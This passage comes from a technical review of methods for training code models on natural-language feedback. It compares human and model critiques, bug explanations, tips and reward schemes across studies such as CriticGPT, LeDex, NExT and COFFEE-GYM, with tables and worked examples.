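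Checking more possibilities also produces more false alarms. CriticGPT reported nonexistent bugs and trivial problems much more often than people did, though less often than ChatGPT. The researchers could use a search procedure to choose between longer critiques that caught more bugs and shorter ones with fewer false claims, but they didn't know which balance would be best for training.

In another test, reviewers started from CriticGPT's comments and could keep, edit, delete or add to them. They often deleted comments and less often added their own. The combined reviews were more comprehensive than those of people alone and about as comprehensive as CriticGPT's. They contained fewer invented bugs than CriticGPT's reviews but more than the human ones. People therefore contributed mainly by removing bad comments. When code has good tests, a computer can do much of this filtering by discarding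 repairs that fail them, so human checking is more valuable where no tests exist.

These results concern the quality of reviews. The researchers did not use the critiques to repair the programs, and they assumed that catching more bugs would lead to a better policy. They say that testing this would have required separate rounds of data collection and training, which was too expensive. They also warn that a critic could introduce its own consistent errors into the training data.

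### Review comments on GitHub

Studies from 2026 show how developers treat model feedback in everyday work on GitHub projects, although the studies don't control who reviews what. *Human-AI Synergy in Agentic Code Review* (2026) examined 278,790 conversations about particular lines of code. AI reviewers included a ready-made code change in 56.6% of their conversations, and human reviewers did so in 20.8%. These changes are convenient for developers, but they bring back the problem of answer leakage for research on diagnosis.

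*Go Home Copilot, You're Drunk* (2026) cites earlier research in which developers left about 60–70% of model-written comments unresolved, and human and AI reviewers emphasized different kinds of problem. *3100 Opinions on Code Review in an AI World* (2026) cites a finding that reviews of code by AI agents concentrate on style over deeper concerns. The share of unresolved comments suggests that reviewers who win a blind comparison of critiques can still raise many points that developers don't consider worth acting on. Neither finding shows that people are more accurate. Developers also ignore correct comments, as Google and Meta found with their suggested edits, and the 60–70% figure means little without a matching figure for human comments.

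### Whether people still have an advantage

The best evidence for a human advantage comes from models that are now very old, namely InstructGPT from 2022 and the March 2023 version of GPT-4 used in the APPS study. Wrong diagnoses could explain most of the gap in the APPS study, and better models should make fewer of them. *FeedbackEval* also suggests that a writer who has the correct program needs little further skill, because even GPT-4o-mini gave useful advice when it had one. Frontier models now solve nearly all of HumanEval and MBPP, so on such tasks they can write a correct program and compare it with the failing one. People therefore probably no longer have an advantage on short, clearly described exercises. This is an inference, since none of these controlled comparisons includes feedback from a model released in 2025 or 2026.

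The inference is weaker for problems that the model still fails, where it most needs help, because it has no correct program to compare with. Tayal and colleagues argue that criticism degrades when the critic shares the writer's blind spots, and that a model can't supply knowledge it lacks. *Looping Is Not Reliability* (2026) cites an experiment in which models often failed to find errors that they could correct once they knew the location. A person can still help by pointing to the right place, even without knowing how to fix the error. A second model could do the same if its weaknesses differed enough from the first model's.

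Model feedback is also better value when tests can check the repairs. Han and colleagues calculated that GPT-4o wrote 15,905 comments for $215, or about 1.4 cents each, and estimated that human comments would cost nearly 70 times as much, at 93 cents each. That estimate assumes 96 seconds per comment, far less than the 50 minutes that CriticGPT's human competitors needed. In the APPS study, human feedback led to only 1.58 times as many working repairs as model feedback. For a training set of ordinary exercises, a researcher could collect more model feedback and discard the failed repairs. Paying people makes more sense for tasks on which model feedback keeps failing.

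These experiments do not test whether the resulting policy would be as good. Only ILF's comparison with InstructGPT trained a policy on both kinds of feedback, and it changed the repairer along with the source of feedback. A better experiment would give one current repair model human and model feedback on the same failures, train a separate copy of the policy on each set of repairs, and compare the copies' first attempts on new tasks. Matching the two sets by cost as well as by number of tasks would show whether the lower cost of model feedback makes up for any loss of quality.

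People have a more lasting advantage when they know something that the task description leaves out. This can happen even in a simple exercise, like the program that sums the three lowest positive numbers. For the list 3, 3, 5, 8, the answer is 11 if repeated numbers count separately and 16 if they don't. A model can point out the ambiguity, but only the person who asked for the program knows which answer they want. The user in the SPLASH dataset who wanted the names of locations instead of their addresses had the same kind of knowledge.

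The comparisons on APPS and MBPP largely exclude such knowledge, because the description and tests already define a correct answer. They measure whether people are better than models at finding bugs, and models have improved quickly at this. Olausson and colleagues note that real software projects leave much more unstated. A model can recover some of it from documentation, earlier reviews or a question to the user, so people don't have to write every comment themselves. But somebody still has to answer the question, because a model can't work out whether a user wanted 11 or 16 just by being good at diagnosing bugs.

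## Training on bug explanations written by models

ILF used comments that paid annotators wrote on failing programs. Later recipes have a model write the feedback instead. This model, which may be the policy itself or a stronger model, reads each of the policy's failing programs with its execution output, then writes an explanation of the bug followed by a repair. The researchers keep the explanations whose repairs pass the tests and fine-tune on them.

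ILF left the comments out of its final training examples, so the policy learned to write a program from a task. Most newer methods instead train the policy to write both an explanation and a repair when given a failing program. This trains it to make better second attempts, but not necessarily better first ones. It also matters whether the explanation is true and whether it adds anything to the repair.

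### Learning from error messages

One way to avoid needing human-written explanations is to train on execution output instead. *LETI* (Wang, Peng and colleagues, 2023) did this with CodeGen models of 350 million and 2 billion parameters. In each round, the model wrote 128 programs for each of 374 MBPP tasks, and the researchers trained it on both the failures and the successes. Each training text began with a marker for a good or bad program, followed by any error message, the task and the program. To get a correct program after training, they put the "good" marker in front of the task.

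They also trained copies with the markers but without the error messages. On new MBPP tasks, the larger model's pass@1 rose from 4.5% to 28.0% with the messages and to 18.5% without them. The smaller model's pass@1 rose from 7.4% to 14.0% with the messages and to 10.8% without them.

The messages clearly helped, but much of what the larger model learned was formatting. Before training, 65% of its programs had syntax errors, because it surrounded its code with irrelevant text. When a short script trimmed that text, the untrained model scored 26.9%, and training raised the score only to 29.5%. On HumanEval, also with trimming, pass@1 fell from 23.7% to 21.6% after training with messages and to 19.9% after training without them.

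With trimming, programs that used an undefined name fell from 810 to 94 out of 8,000, while programs that ran but gave a wrong answer rose from 3,835 to 4,376. An undefined name appears in the error message, so the model can connect the message to the mistake. Wang and colleagues consider the message from a failed assertion no more informative than a label marking the program as wrong. The program that sums the three smallest numbers fails in this way, and explanations should help most with this kind of failure.

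*Form, Not Content?* (İşcan, 2026) applied the shuffled-feedback control to training in a small experiment. İşcan trained adapters (small sets of extra weights) for small code models, one on real errors and another on errors assigned to the wrong tasks. With four attempts per task, the model passed the public tests on 8 difficult tasks with the first adapter, 10 with the second, and 8 with no adapter. These counts are too small to show that error content makes no difference, and İşcan did not test for equivalence or run the hidden tests. The results do suggest that a few hundred examples are not enough for a small model to benefit noticeably.

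### Adding explanations to the training data

Zheng, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *OpenCodeInterpreter*, trained models on Code-Feedback, a dataset of multi-turn conversations whose requests come from open-source datasets and the programming-exercise site LeetCode. The conversations include execution output and guidance of the kind a user might give, and each reply mixes explanation with code. The researchers call the guidance "human feedback", but they built the conversations with GPT-3.5-Turbo and GPT-4, according to *LeDex* (Jiang, Li and colleagues, 2024).

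Every reply in Code-Feedback combines text and code, so the effect of the explanations can't be determined from a model's score after training on the dataset alone. Measuring that effect would require comparing the model with a second one trained on the same conversations without the explanations.

Ni, Allamanis and colleagues (2024) made such a comparison in *NExT*. Their method gives the model a program with an execution trace in its comments, which record how the variables change as each line runs. In the summing program, a comment beside `lst.sort()` would show the sorted list, still containing the negative number and the zero.

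The researchers collected 10,047 failing programs for MBPP tasks and kept the ones that their model, PaLM 2-L, repaired at most 10% of the time. For each of these, the model wrote 32 explanations with repairs. The researchers automatically discarded explanations whose repairs failed and fine-tuned the original model on the rest. They repeated the cycle for ten rounds, each time using the latest model to write new examples, so no explanations came from a stronger model.

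On 1,468 failing programs for other MBPP tasks, the share repaired in one attempt rose from 23.2% to 49.3%. The 49.3% is slightly inflated because the researchers used the same programs to choose the best of the ten rounds. A copy trained to write repairs without explanations did about as well at pass@1. The model trained with explanations did better at pass@10, and its lead grew over the rounds, so explaining seems to have made its repairs more varied.

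The researchers also tested the models on 164 buggy versions of HumanEval programs. The table shows the percentage repaired in one attempt.

| Training | With traces | Without traces |
|---|---|---|
| None | 32.2 | 30.3 |
| Repairs only | 44.5 | 31.4 |
| Explanations and repairs | 42.5 | 38.1 |

With traces, leaving out the explanations made a difference of only 2 points, which is well within chance for 164 programs. Without traces, explanations added 6.7 points, plausibly because a model without a trace has to work out what the program does, and writing an explanation helps it do so. The larger gap may still be partly due to chance, but it is the best evidence in these studies that explanations add something to the repairs.

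Explaining a bug before repairing it helped models only after they had been trained to do so. When Ni and colleagues prompted six models without this training to explain the bug first, the average repair rate on the HumanEval programs fell from 56.2% to 48.4%. PaLM 2-L often described exceptions that did not appear in the execution trace.

### Explanations from a stronger model

LeDex uses more data and, in its main version, a stronger teacher model. Jiang and colleagues took about 12,000 problems from MBPP, APPS and CodeContests, another collection of contest problems. Two open models, StarCoder and Code Llama, wrote up to 20 programs for each problem, and 40,780 of the distinct programs failed. GPT-3.5-Turbo then received each failing program with its execution output and wrote ten explanations and repairs. It repaired 13,735 of the programs, about a third.

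Each accepted repair became two training examples. Both gave the model the task, the failing program and the execution output as input, so it did not learn to write the failing program. One example trained the model to write the repair directly, and the other trained it to explain the bug before repairing it. The training set also included correct first attempts.

The table shows how often the trained models repaired their own failing programs, averaged over the original and extended versions of MBPP and HumanEval. In each pair, the first percentage is for direct repair and the second is for repair after an explanation.

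| Model | Before training | After fine-tuning | After reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|---|
| StarCoder 15B | 6.9 / 6.4 | 16.3 / 16.6 | 17.5 / 17.6 |
| Code Llama 7B | 8.7 / 8.1 | 18.1 / 17.6 | 20.0 / 20.8 |
| Code Llama 13B | 11.6 / 12.0 | 19.0 / 20.1 | 22.6 / 23.5 |

In LeDex, fine-tuning made a large difference, and explaining the bug before repairing it made very little, at most 1.1 points. However, each comparison used the same model with and without the explanation step, and training on explanations may also have improved its direct repairs. Testing this would require a copy trained only on repairs, which LeDex doesn't include.

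The researchers trained a copy of Code Llama 7B only on correct first attempts, with no repairs or explanations. Its first attempts were about as good as those of the fully trained model, with a pass@1 of 46.2% against 48.9% on MBPP and 40.1% against 37.0% on HumanEval. After one direct repair of each failure, the fully trained model was well ahead, with 58.1% against 49.2% on MBPP and 52.7% against 42.9% on HumanEval. The extra data therefore taught the model to repair programs but did not reliably improve its first attempts, which ILF was designed to do.

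LeDex has no resampling baseline, but its reported pass@1 and pass@10 allow a rough estimate of one. This estimate assumes that the difficulty of MBPP tasks follows a beta distribution, a common choice for rates between 0 and 1. Before training, Code Llama 7B would solve about 48% of the tasks with two fresh attempts, compared with 44% with one attempt and one repair. After fine-tuning, it would solve about 57% with two fresh attempts and 58% with an attempt and a repair. Training seems to have brought repair level with resampling on this benchmark, which is a smaller improvement than the doubled repair rates suggest.

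A stronger teacher model helped but wasn't essential. After training on GPT-3.5-Turbo's explanations and repairs, Code Llama 7B reached a pass@1 of 57.2% after direct repairs on MBPP and HumanEval combined. It reached 51.1% after training on its own explanations and repairs, and 42.8% with prompting and no training. More than half of the gain therefore required no outside knowledge except the tests.

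### Rewarding the explanation separately

After fine-tuning, Jiang and colleagues used PPO to reward the explanation and the repair separately. The reward for a repair combines the share of tests it passes with its similarity to repairs that passed. The explanation's reward is

$$R(e) = \frac{50\,S(e) - 35}{3}$$

where S(e) is the average similarity between the new explanation and the accepted explanations for the same failing program. To measure similarity, a language model turns each text into a list of numbers that represents its meaning. A similarity of 0.7 gives a reward of 0, a similarity of 1 gives 5, and a similarity of 0.4 gives −5.

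LeDex applies the explanation's reward at the end of the explanation and the repair's reward at the end of the repair. With a single reward, training could penalize a good explanation because the repair after it failed. Separating the rewards seems sensible, but LeDex doesn't test PPO without the explanation reward, so it's unclear how much that reward contributed to the improvement in the last column of the table.

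The explanations used as the standard of comparison can themselves be wrong, because Jiang and colleagues count an explanation as correct if the repair that came with it passed the tests. If several accepted explanations share a mistake, a model that repeats it earns a high reward.

Developers rated StarCoder's explanations higher after training, but the explanations were still often wrong. On a scale from 1 to 5, its explanations averaged 1.73 before training, 2.60 after fine-tuning and 2.76 after reinforcement learning. Explanations from the teacher, GPT-3.5-Turbo, averaged 3.21. A correctness score of 3 means that about half of the explanation is wrong, so the teacher was not a reliable source of correct explanations. These ratings cover explanations in general, and the accepted ones may be better.

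### A false explanation that passes the tests

A repair model can ignore bad advice, or follow it and fix the real bug along the way. Chen and colleagues saw InstructGPT write correct repairs after incorrect feedback, and one of their published examples shows how this can happen. The task is to find the angle of a complex number from its real part `a` and its imaginary part `b`. The policy wrote:

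```python
import cmath
def angle_complex(a, b):
    return cmath.phase(complex(a, b))
```

The test calls the function with 0 and `1j`, Python's notation for the imaginary unit, and expects 1.57 (π/2). The program returns 3.14 because its call to `complex` multiplies the second argument by the imaginary unit. Since `1j` is already imaginary, the result is −1, whose angle is π. A human annotator correctly advised adding the two numbers. InstructGPT instead recommended calculating the angle with a different function, `atan2`.

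That advice is wrong, because `cmath.phase` already calculates the angle correctly. Now suppose that a repair model (this step is invented) reads the advice and writes:

```python
import math
def angle_complex(a, b):
    z = a + b
    return math.atan2(z.imag, z.real)
```

This program uses `atan2`, as the explanation recommends, but it passes the tests because of `a + b`, which the explanation doesn't mention. A filter based only on test results accepts the pair. This would do no harm in ILF's format, since the policy would learn only the correct program, but in LeDex's format the policy would also learn to respond to a wrong angle by recommending a different function.

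Four checks would catch the error:

- Make only the recommended change. With `atan2` in place of `cmath.phase` and the call to `complex` left alone, the program still returns 3.14.
- Make the rest of the repair without the recommended change. `cmath.phase(a + b)` passes, so `atan2` was unnecessary.
- Compare the explanation with an execution trace. The trace would show that the number is already −1 before the program calculates its angle. A trace would also expose the invented exceptions in PaLM 2-L's explanations.
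- Test the explanation on a weaker model, as Phung and colleagues did with simulated students. A model that follows the advice literally would keep the call to `complex` and fail.

The first check works only if the repairer makes the requested change and nothing else, and a capable model may make other changes too. Neither NExT nor LeDex used any of these checks to filter its training data.

How many false explanations survive depends on how well the repair model copes with bad advice. Let t be the share of explanations that are true, and let a and b be the chances that a repair passes after a true and a false one. The share of false explanations in the training set is then

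$$\frac{(1-t)\,b}{t\,a + (1-t)\,b}$$

Ni and colleagues judged only about 30% of PaLM 2-L's explanations correct before training. Suppose that repairs pass the tests 60% of the time after a correct explanation. If they pass 10% of the time after a false explanation, 28% of the accepted explanations are false. If they pass 30% of the time after a false explanation, 54% of the accepted explanations are false. So for a given quality of explanation, the test filter is less informative when the repair model is better at fixing bugs unaided.

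NExT's results fit this account. Training more than doubled the share of programs that PaLM 2-L repaired, a gain of 26.1 percentage points. When Ni and colleagues gave its explanations to two smaller models, the smaller models' average repair rate rose by only 6.3 points, from 22.5% to 28.8%. The difference between these gains may be partly due to the smaller models' own limits. Human raters' scores for explanations of 104 bugs also rose, from 34.9% to 50.5% of the maximum. Selecting explanations by their repairs therefore improved them on average, but many were still wrong or only partly right.

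A false bug explanation could waste the time of a developer who reads it. False explanations also matter for a model trained only to write feedback, because feedback is its only output. They do less damage when nobody reads them and automated tests check every repair.

### Correcting code before running it

The repair models in LETI's successors still read execution output when people use them. *ReflexiCoder* (Jiang, Shen and colleagues, 2026) trained an 8-billion-parameter model to write a program, look for bugs and possible optimizations, and correct the program without running anything. The training used only reinforcement learning, with rewards covering the whole sequence, so it required no collection of explanations for the model to imitate.

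ReflexiCoder-8B scored 94.5% on HumanEval, 81.8% on MBPP and 52.2% on LiveCodeBench in a single attempt, which is strong for an open model of its size. It also used about 40% fewer tokens than the models it started from. However, these scores measure only the final program, and reinforcement learning can also improve the program written before any reflection. Isolating the effect of reflection would require a copy trained with the same rewards but no reflection, or at least the pass rates before and after each correction.

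False explanations are a problem here too. A correct final program doesn't show that the model found a real bug, since its first version may already have been correct. It would be informative to count how often reflection fixes a wrong program and how often it breaks a correct one.

### Turning repairs into advice

Explanations normally come after a failure, but in *TIPCODER*, Chen, Wu and colleagues (2026) trained a separate model to give advice before the code model's first attempt. For example, a useful tip for a task about removing duplicates might clarify whether to keep one copy of a repeated number or none.

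To collect training data, the researchers had Gemini 3 Pro debug programs for difficult problems and kept cases in which the first program failed and a later one passed within three turns. They removed the code from each record to avoid leaking the answer. Gemini then identified what the first attempt had overlooked and turned it into a tip. A smaller model attempted the problem with the tip, and if it failed, Gemini could revise the tip up to twice. This produced 2,126 problem-tip pairs.

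This filter is stricter than LeDex's, because the tip has to work for a model that hasn't seen the failed program or its repair. A useless tip can still pass by luck, because the problems included any that the smaller model solved less than half the time. If that model solves a problem 40% of the time and tips make no difference, it has a 78% chance (1 − 0.6³) of solving it with at least one of three tips.

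The researchers fine-tuned Qwen3-4B on the tips and then trained it further with GRPO. The main part of the reward is the pass rate with the tip minus the pass rate without it, so a tip earns nothing on a problem the code model already solves. A tip that turns a failing program into a fully correct one earns 1, even if the failing program passed some of the tests.

When a user submits a problem, the code model writes one program with the tip and one without. A third model chooses between them by scoring the code without running it. The table gives pass@1 averaged over extended versions of HumanEval and MBPP and over BigCodeBench, which has more realistic programming tasks. Every method except the single attempt uses the same scoring model.

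| Code model | Single attempt | Best of two attempts | Untrained tips | Fine-tuned tips | Tips after GRPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-Coder 7B | 53.8 | 56.5 | 59.4 | 60.6 | 61.2 |
| DeepSeek-Coder-V2-Lite | 60.5 | 61.3 | 64.4 | 63.5 | 65.3 |
| Qwen2.5-Coder 7B | 61.7 | 64.2 | 67.1 | 66.8 | 68.6 |
| Qwen3-Coder 30B | 69.7 | 68.5 | 69.6 | 70.7 | 71.1 |

Much of the gain over a single attempt came from having any tip, even one from an untrained model. Fine-tuning on lessons from repairs helped two of the four code models and slightly hurt the other two. The full training beat tips from an untrained model for all four, by 0.9 to 1.8 points. In this experiment, rewarding tips for their effect helped more consistently than imitating tips that had passed a filter.

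The advantage of tips narrowed as the resampling budget grew. With Qwen2.5-Coder 7B on BigCodeBench, tips scored 43.9% using about 2,500 tokens per problem, while choosing the best of eight fresh attempts scored 44.6% using about 5,800. On the extended HumanEval, tips scored 88.2%, compared with 84.2% for sixteen fresh attempts.

Tips can also break correct programs. Across 6,504 cases from the extended HumanEval and MBPP, the scoring model chose the program written with the tip 2,187 times. In 310 of these, the tip had turned a wrong program into a correct one, and in 117 it had done the reverse. Tips that clarified the requirements helped most, fixing 134 programs and breaking 25. Tips about formulas and numerical precision fixed 14 and broke 21. One correct program became wrong after a tip included an instruction for the code model to ignore letter case, which the task did not require.

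## Training a model to write useful feedback

In the TIPCODER experiment, rewarding tips for their effect worked more reliably than imitating tips that had passed a filter. A feedback model, which reads a task and a program and writes what is wrong, can also be trained either way. Fine-tuning teaches the model to imitate existing feedback, including its mistakes. With reinforcement learning, the model can try many comments on the same program, but researchers need a way to score them. They can ask people which comment is best, check whether the comment's verdict on the program is right, or give the comment to a repair model and test the repaired program.

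### Human ratings

McAleese and colleagues used human ratings to train CriticGPT. Such ratings are unreliable when nobody knows what is wrong with the program. Contractors who compared the same two critiques of ordinary ChatGPT code often disagreed about which was better.

The researchers therefore created programs with known bugs. A contractor inserted a subtle bug into code written by ChatGPT and described the bug as a reviewer would. The same contractor then ranked this description alongside three model-written critiques, and recorded whether each critique mentioned the bug. Contractors agreed with one another more often on these programs.

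The researchers used the rankings to train a reward model, which predicts how highly a person would rate a critique. They then used PPO to train CriticGPT to write critiques that the reward model scored highly. Versions trained without inserted bugs did much worse in automated tests, even on bugs that ChatGPT had made by itself. The researchers suspect that inconsistent rankings produced a worse reward model.

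By a rough extrapolation, a model without this training would need about 30 times as much pretraining compute to catch as many inserted bugs. However, the training also taught CriticGPT to leave out many types of error that were rare among the inserted bugs. A feedback model trained this way depends on contractors inserting the kinds of bugs that models write.

### Bugs found and bugs invented

Longer critiques catch more bugs but also invent more. After PPO, CriticGPT made few false claims but missed more real problems. McAleese and colleagues adjusted this balance with a search. CriticGPT writes several possible comments, keeps the two versions that the reward model scores highest, and extends them with further comments. After four rounds it has 28 critiques, and the search selects the one with the highest value of

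$$r + \lambda n$$

where r is the reward model's score, n is the number of code passages the critique comments on, and λ is a setting that favours longer critiques. Suppose one critique has two comments and a score of 1.0, and another has five comments and a score of 0.4. With λ = 0.1 the totals are 1.2 and 0.9, so the search selects the short critique. With λ = 0.3 they are 1.6 and 1.9, and it selects the long one.

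Critiques averaged two to five comments across the four settings the researchers tried. A high λ makes more sense when tests will check each repair, since an invented bug then wastes only some computing time. When a person has to investigate every claim, a lower λ is probably better.

### Helping people check code

McAleese and colleagues wanted to help people supervise code that they could not check alone. Researchers call this aim scalable oversight, and it is broader than code review. Companies train models partly on people's ratings, and people can't rate a program reliably if they miss its bugs. A model that points out the bugs might make such supervision possible.

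In one experiment, the researchers ran CriticGPT on ChatGPT training examples, mostly not code, that a contractor had rated as flawless. When CriticGPT reported a problem, a contractor reviewed the example again with the critique. In 24% of these reviews, the contractor agreed that the problem substantially lowered the rating. When a second contractor reviewed "flawless" examples without critiques, only 6% received similarly low ratings.

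This is evidence that critiques help people notice problems, but the comparison exaggerates the benefit. The 24% covers only examples that CriticGPT had flagged, which were probably worse than average. Some critiques may also have persuaded reviewers that harmless details were serious faults.

Critiques helped less with difficult competition problems. Contractors saw two programs, one that passed its tests and one that failed, and had 20 minutes to pick the correct one without running either. Giving them a critique of each program made no significant difference. The researchers had drawn many samples to find correct programs, and they suspect that a single critique was not enough to find the remaining bugs.

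The competition experiment used an early version of the critic without the search, so it is weak evidence about current models. It is still the closest test of the claim about supervision, because much of the other evidence concerns bugs that a person had inserted or already noticed. People can often confirm such a bug once a critique points to it. The 2024 results don't show that critiques help when people would struggle to confirm the bug even with a hint.

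### Rewarding the verdict

If a program has tests, a computer can score a verdict on it without human raters. *CodeRL* (2022) used an early form of this idea. It trained a critic, a smaller model than the policy, to predict whether a program would fail to compile, crash, fail a test or pass, but not to write feedback.

*Critique-Coder* (Ruan, Jiang and colleagues, 2025) trained models to write a critique of a program that ends in "true" or "false". The reward is 1 if this verdict matches the test results and 0 if it doesn't, and the rest of the critique doesn't affect it. The researchers wanted a better policy rather than a separate feedback model, so they trained the same model to judge programs and to write them.

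The training data came from 23,069 programming problems. On 20% of them, the model being trained judged programs written by another model. On the rest, it wrote its own programs and earned a reward equal to the share of tests they passed. The table gives the average of five scores from four coding benchmarks.

| Share of judging tasks in training | Qwen3-4B | Qwen3-8B |
|---|---|---|
| No training | 44.8 | 48.0 |
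| 0% | 45.7 | 49.8 |
| 20% | 47.2 | 51.5 |
| 50% | 46.2 | Not tested |
| 100% | 44.5 | Not tested |

Replacing a fifth of the writing tasks with judging tasks added about 1.5 points. The gain is small, but the mixed training matched or beat ordinary reinforcement learning on every benchmark at both model sizes. The smaller model's second-largest gain, after one on BigCodeBench, was on LiveCodeBench, where its score rose from 56.6% to 59.0%. That score may be slightly inflated, because the researchers also used LiveCodeBench to choose which version of the model to keep. Training only on judging tasks lowered the average, presumably because the model no longer practised writing complete programs.

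Labels based on test results can also be wrong. Some correct programs ran too slowly and timed out, so Ruan and colleagues counted a program as correct if it passed more than 80% of its tests. A program that fails 5 of 30 tests counts as correct under this rule. The program that sums the three smallest numbers could be mislabeled this way if few of its tests had a zero or a negative number among the three lowest. A model that noticed the missing condition and answered "false" would then get no reward.

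Learning to judge programs did not make the 4B model good at choosing among its own programs. The researchers had it write 10 programs for each LiveCodeBench problem and judge each one 64 times, but keeping the program with the most "true" verdicts did not improve the score. They think the training helps the model while it is still reasoning about a problem, and that judging a finished program without the reasoning is harder.

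Another possible reason is that the model practised on a different model's mistakes, whereas its own reasoning had already failed to catch the errors in its own programs. Tayal and colleagues cite evidence that feedback from a separately trained critic improves reasoning more than self-criticism does, which fits this explanation.

### A right verdict with a useless explanation

A verdict is only one bit, so a model can get it right for the wrong reason. Suppose one critique of the summing program claims that the list should be in descending order, another explains that the program must ignore zeros and negative numbers, and both end in "false". Both earn a reward of 1, but the first would mislead a repair model.

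A model can also do well at judging programs by guessing. The model that supplied programs for Critique-Coder solved about 32% of the problems. If the judging tasks reflected that rate, a model that always answered "false" would be correct up to two-thirds of the time.

*Teaching Language Models to Critique via Reinforcement Learning* (Xie, Chen and colleagues, 2025) measures verdicts and repairs separately. Its method, CTRL, trains Qwen2.5-Coder 32B to write feedback. The model is first fine-tuned on feedback with correct verdicts, then rewarded when its feedback leads to a successful repair. The table shows results on CodeContests, where the original model solved 7.9% of the problems without any repair. The verdict score (macro F1) reflects both missed errors and false alarms, and a perfect judge would score 100. The other columns are percentages of all problems after one repair.

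| Feedback model | Verdict score | Wrong programs fixed | Correct programs broken | Solved after one repair |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 61.2 | 2.3 | 1.8 | 8.4 |
| After fine-tuning | 68.6 | 3.5 | 3.0 | 8.4 |
| After repair rewards | 69.1 | 4.7 | 0.9 | 11.8 |

Verdict accuracy was a poor guide to whether the feedback was useful. Fine-tuning greatly improved the verdicts but left the share of solved problems unchanged, because the repair model broke enough correct programs to offset the extra successful repairs. The second stage barely changed the verdict score but produced most of the improvement in repairs.

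Models that write critiques can find bugs that classifiers miss. McAleese and colleagues trained separate classifiers to predict whether a program contained an inserted bug. On the tenth of cases where the largest classifier was most confidently wrong, the critique models found the bug about 54% of the time. Asking a model to look for specific faults seems to draw out knowledge that a single prediction does not.

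### Rewarding a successful repair

The most direct test of feedback is whether it helps somebody fix the program. Let x be the task, y₀ the failing program and f the feedback. A repair model π_ψ, whose weights stay fixed, writes a repair y₁, and R(y₁, x) is 1 if the repair passes all its tests and 0 otherwise. The reward for the feedback is the expected pass rate of the repairs, which researchers estimate by sampling m of them:

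$$r(f) = \mathbb{E}_{y_1 \sim \pi_\psi(\cdot \mid x,\, y_0,\, f)}\big[R(y_1, x)\big] \approx \frac{1}{m}\sum_{j=1}^{m} R\big(y_1^{(j)}, x\big)$$

Training adjusts the feedback model to write feedback with a higher average r(f). Nobody has to rate the feedback or supply a correct explanation.

Suppose a feedback model writes two comments on the summing program, and a repair model makes ten repairs from each. The first comment points out that the program should sum only positive numbers. Six of the ten repairs pass, so its reward is 0.6. The second warns that sorting the list in place also changes the caller's copy, which is true but unrelated to the failed test. Two repairs still pass because the repair model finds the real bug, so the reward is 0.2. With GRPO, the group average is 0.4, and the comments receive advantages of +0.2 and −0.2. The useful comment thus earns a higher reward than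 the irrelevant one, although both are accurate.

These rewards contain sampling noise. If the true pass rates are 0.6 and 0.2, the useful comment scores higher about 96% of the time with ten repairs per comment, but only 48% of the time with one. With one repair per comment, the two tie 44% of the time, and the irrelevant comment scores higher 8% of the time.

Xie and colleagues used one repair per comment and compared eight comments on each program. They trained on 18,820 problems with four programs for each, so one pass through the data required about 600,000 repairs. Ten repairs per comment would have required about six million. Basing each reward on one repair makes it noisy, which slows learning, but the noise averages out over many updates and doesn't consistently favour bad feedback.

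Noise does more damage when researchers keep only the comment with the best score. If ten comments each lead to a passing repair 20% of the time, and each is scored on a single repair, there is an 89% chance (1 − 0.8¹⁰) that at least one repair passes. A comment whose repair passes then gets a perfect score, although it is no better than the others.

Answer leakage distorts the reward in a different way. Suppose the feedback model writes a comment containing the line `lst = [x for x in lst if x > 0]`, and the repair model copies it successfully in all ten attempts.

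| Feedback | Passing repairs | Reward | Advantage without the leaked line | Advantage with the leaked line |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The task asks only for positive numbers | 6 of 10 | 0.6 | +0.2 | 0 |
| Sorting changes the caller's list | 2 of 10 | 0.2 | −0.2 | −0.4 |
| Add this line before the sort | 10 of 10 | 1.0 | Not in the group | +0.4 |

The leaked line raises the group average to 0.6, so the good diagnosis no longer has a positive advantage. Training would push the feedback model toward supplying code instead of diagnoses. Sampling more repairs per comment would not help, because the leaked line does have a higher pass rate.

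### Making the repair model follow feedback

The reward also depends on the repair model. If it can fix the program regardless of the feedback, good and bad feedback get nearly the same reward. Phung and colleagues ran into this problem when they tested explanations on simulated students, so they chose a weak student. In *COFFEE-GYM*, Chae, Kwon and colleagues (2024) instead trained a repair model to depend more on the feedback.

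The dataset contains 44,782 examples drawn from a programming contest site, where users revise and resubmit a program until it passes. The mistakes in these submissions are more varied than those in model-written programs. To produce correct feedback, GPT-3.5 compared a failing submission with the user's final, correct one and described the change needed. To produce incorrect feedback, it described the change from one failing submission to the next. DeepSeek-Coder 7B was then trained to write a correct program when given correct feedback and a wrong one when given incorrect feedback.

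The table shows how often different repair models produced a program that passed all its tests.

| Repair model | With correct feedback | With incorrect feedback |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4-Turbo | 53.0% | 51.8% |
| GPT-3.5-Turbo | 43.4% | 33.6% |
| DeepSeek-Coder 7B, original | 36.0% | 28.8% |
| DeepSeek-Coder 7B, trained on correct feedback | 36.4% | 28.4% |
| DeepSeek-Coder 7B, trained on both kinds | 52.0% | 28.4% |

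GPT-4-Turbo was almost useless for scoring feedback because its pass rate was nearly as high with incorrect feedback as with correct feedback. Training DeepSeek-Coder on both correct and incorrect feedback widened the gap between its two pass rates from about 7 points to nearly 24. Surprisingly, the gap widened because the pass rate with correct feedback rose, while the pass rate with incorrect feedback hardly changed.

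Even this repair model's score only weakly predicts whether a single comment is correct. The correlation between the score and the correct or incorrect label was 0.149, compared with 0.135 when GPT-4-Turbo rated the feedback directly. The labels also contain errors, since GPT-3.5 wrote the feedback and human raters gave a sample of it an average of 3.88 out of 5 for correctness.

Chae and colleagues defined the reward as the share of tests that a repair passes, using about 36 tests per problem. This gives some credit for partial progress, but also for a repair that changes nothing. In a sample of 200 wrong programs, the average program already passed 34% of its tests.

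The researchers first fine-tuned a 7-billion-parameter feedback model on the correct feedback, then compared several ways of using the reward. PPO worked best, beating both fine-tuning on the best of ten comments and DPO, which learns from pairs of preferred and rejected texts. The researchers attribute this to PPO's continual updates during training. Chance may also have contributed, because the other two methods selected comments by their highest or lowest score and may have picked some that got those scores by luck.

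The original DeepSeek-Coder 7B repaired 47.2% of 180 held-out contest programs with feedback from the PPO model, up from 33.8% without feedback. With feedback from GPT-4-Turbo, it repaired 44.4%, and the difference between the two could easily be due to chance. Feedback from DeepSeek-Coder itself, without the feedback training, lowered the rate to 28.3%. On HumanEval, the PPO model's feedback kept improving programs over several rounds of repair.

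### CTRL's two stages

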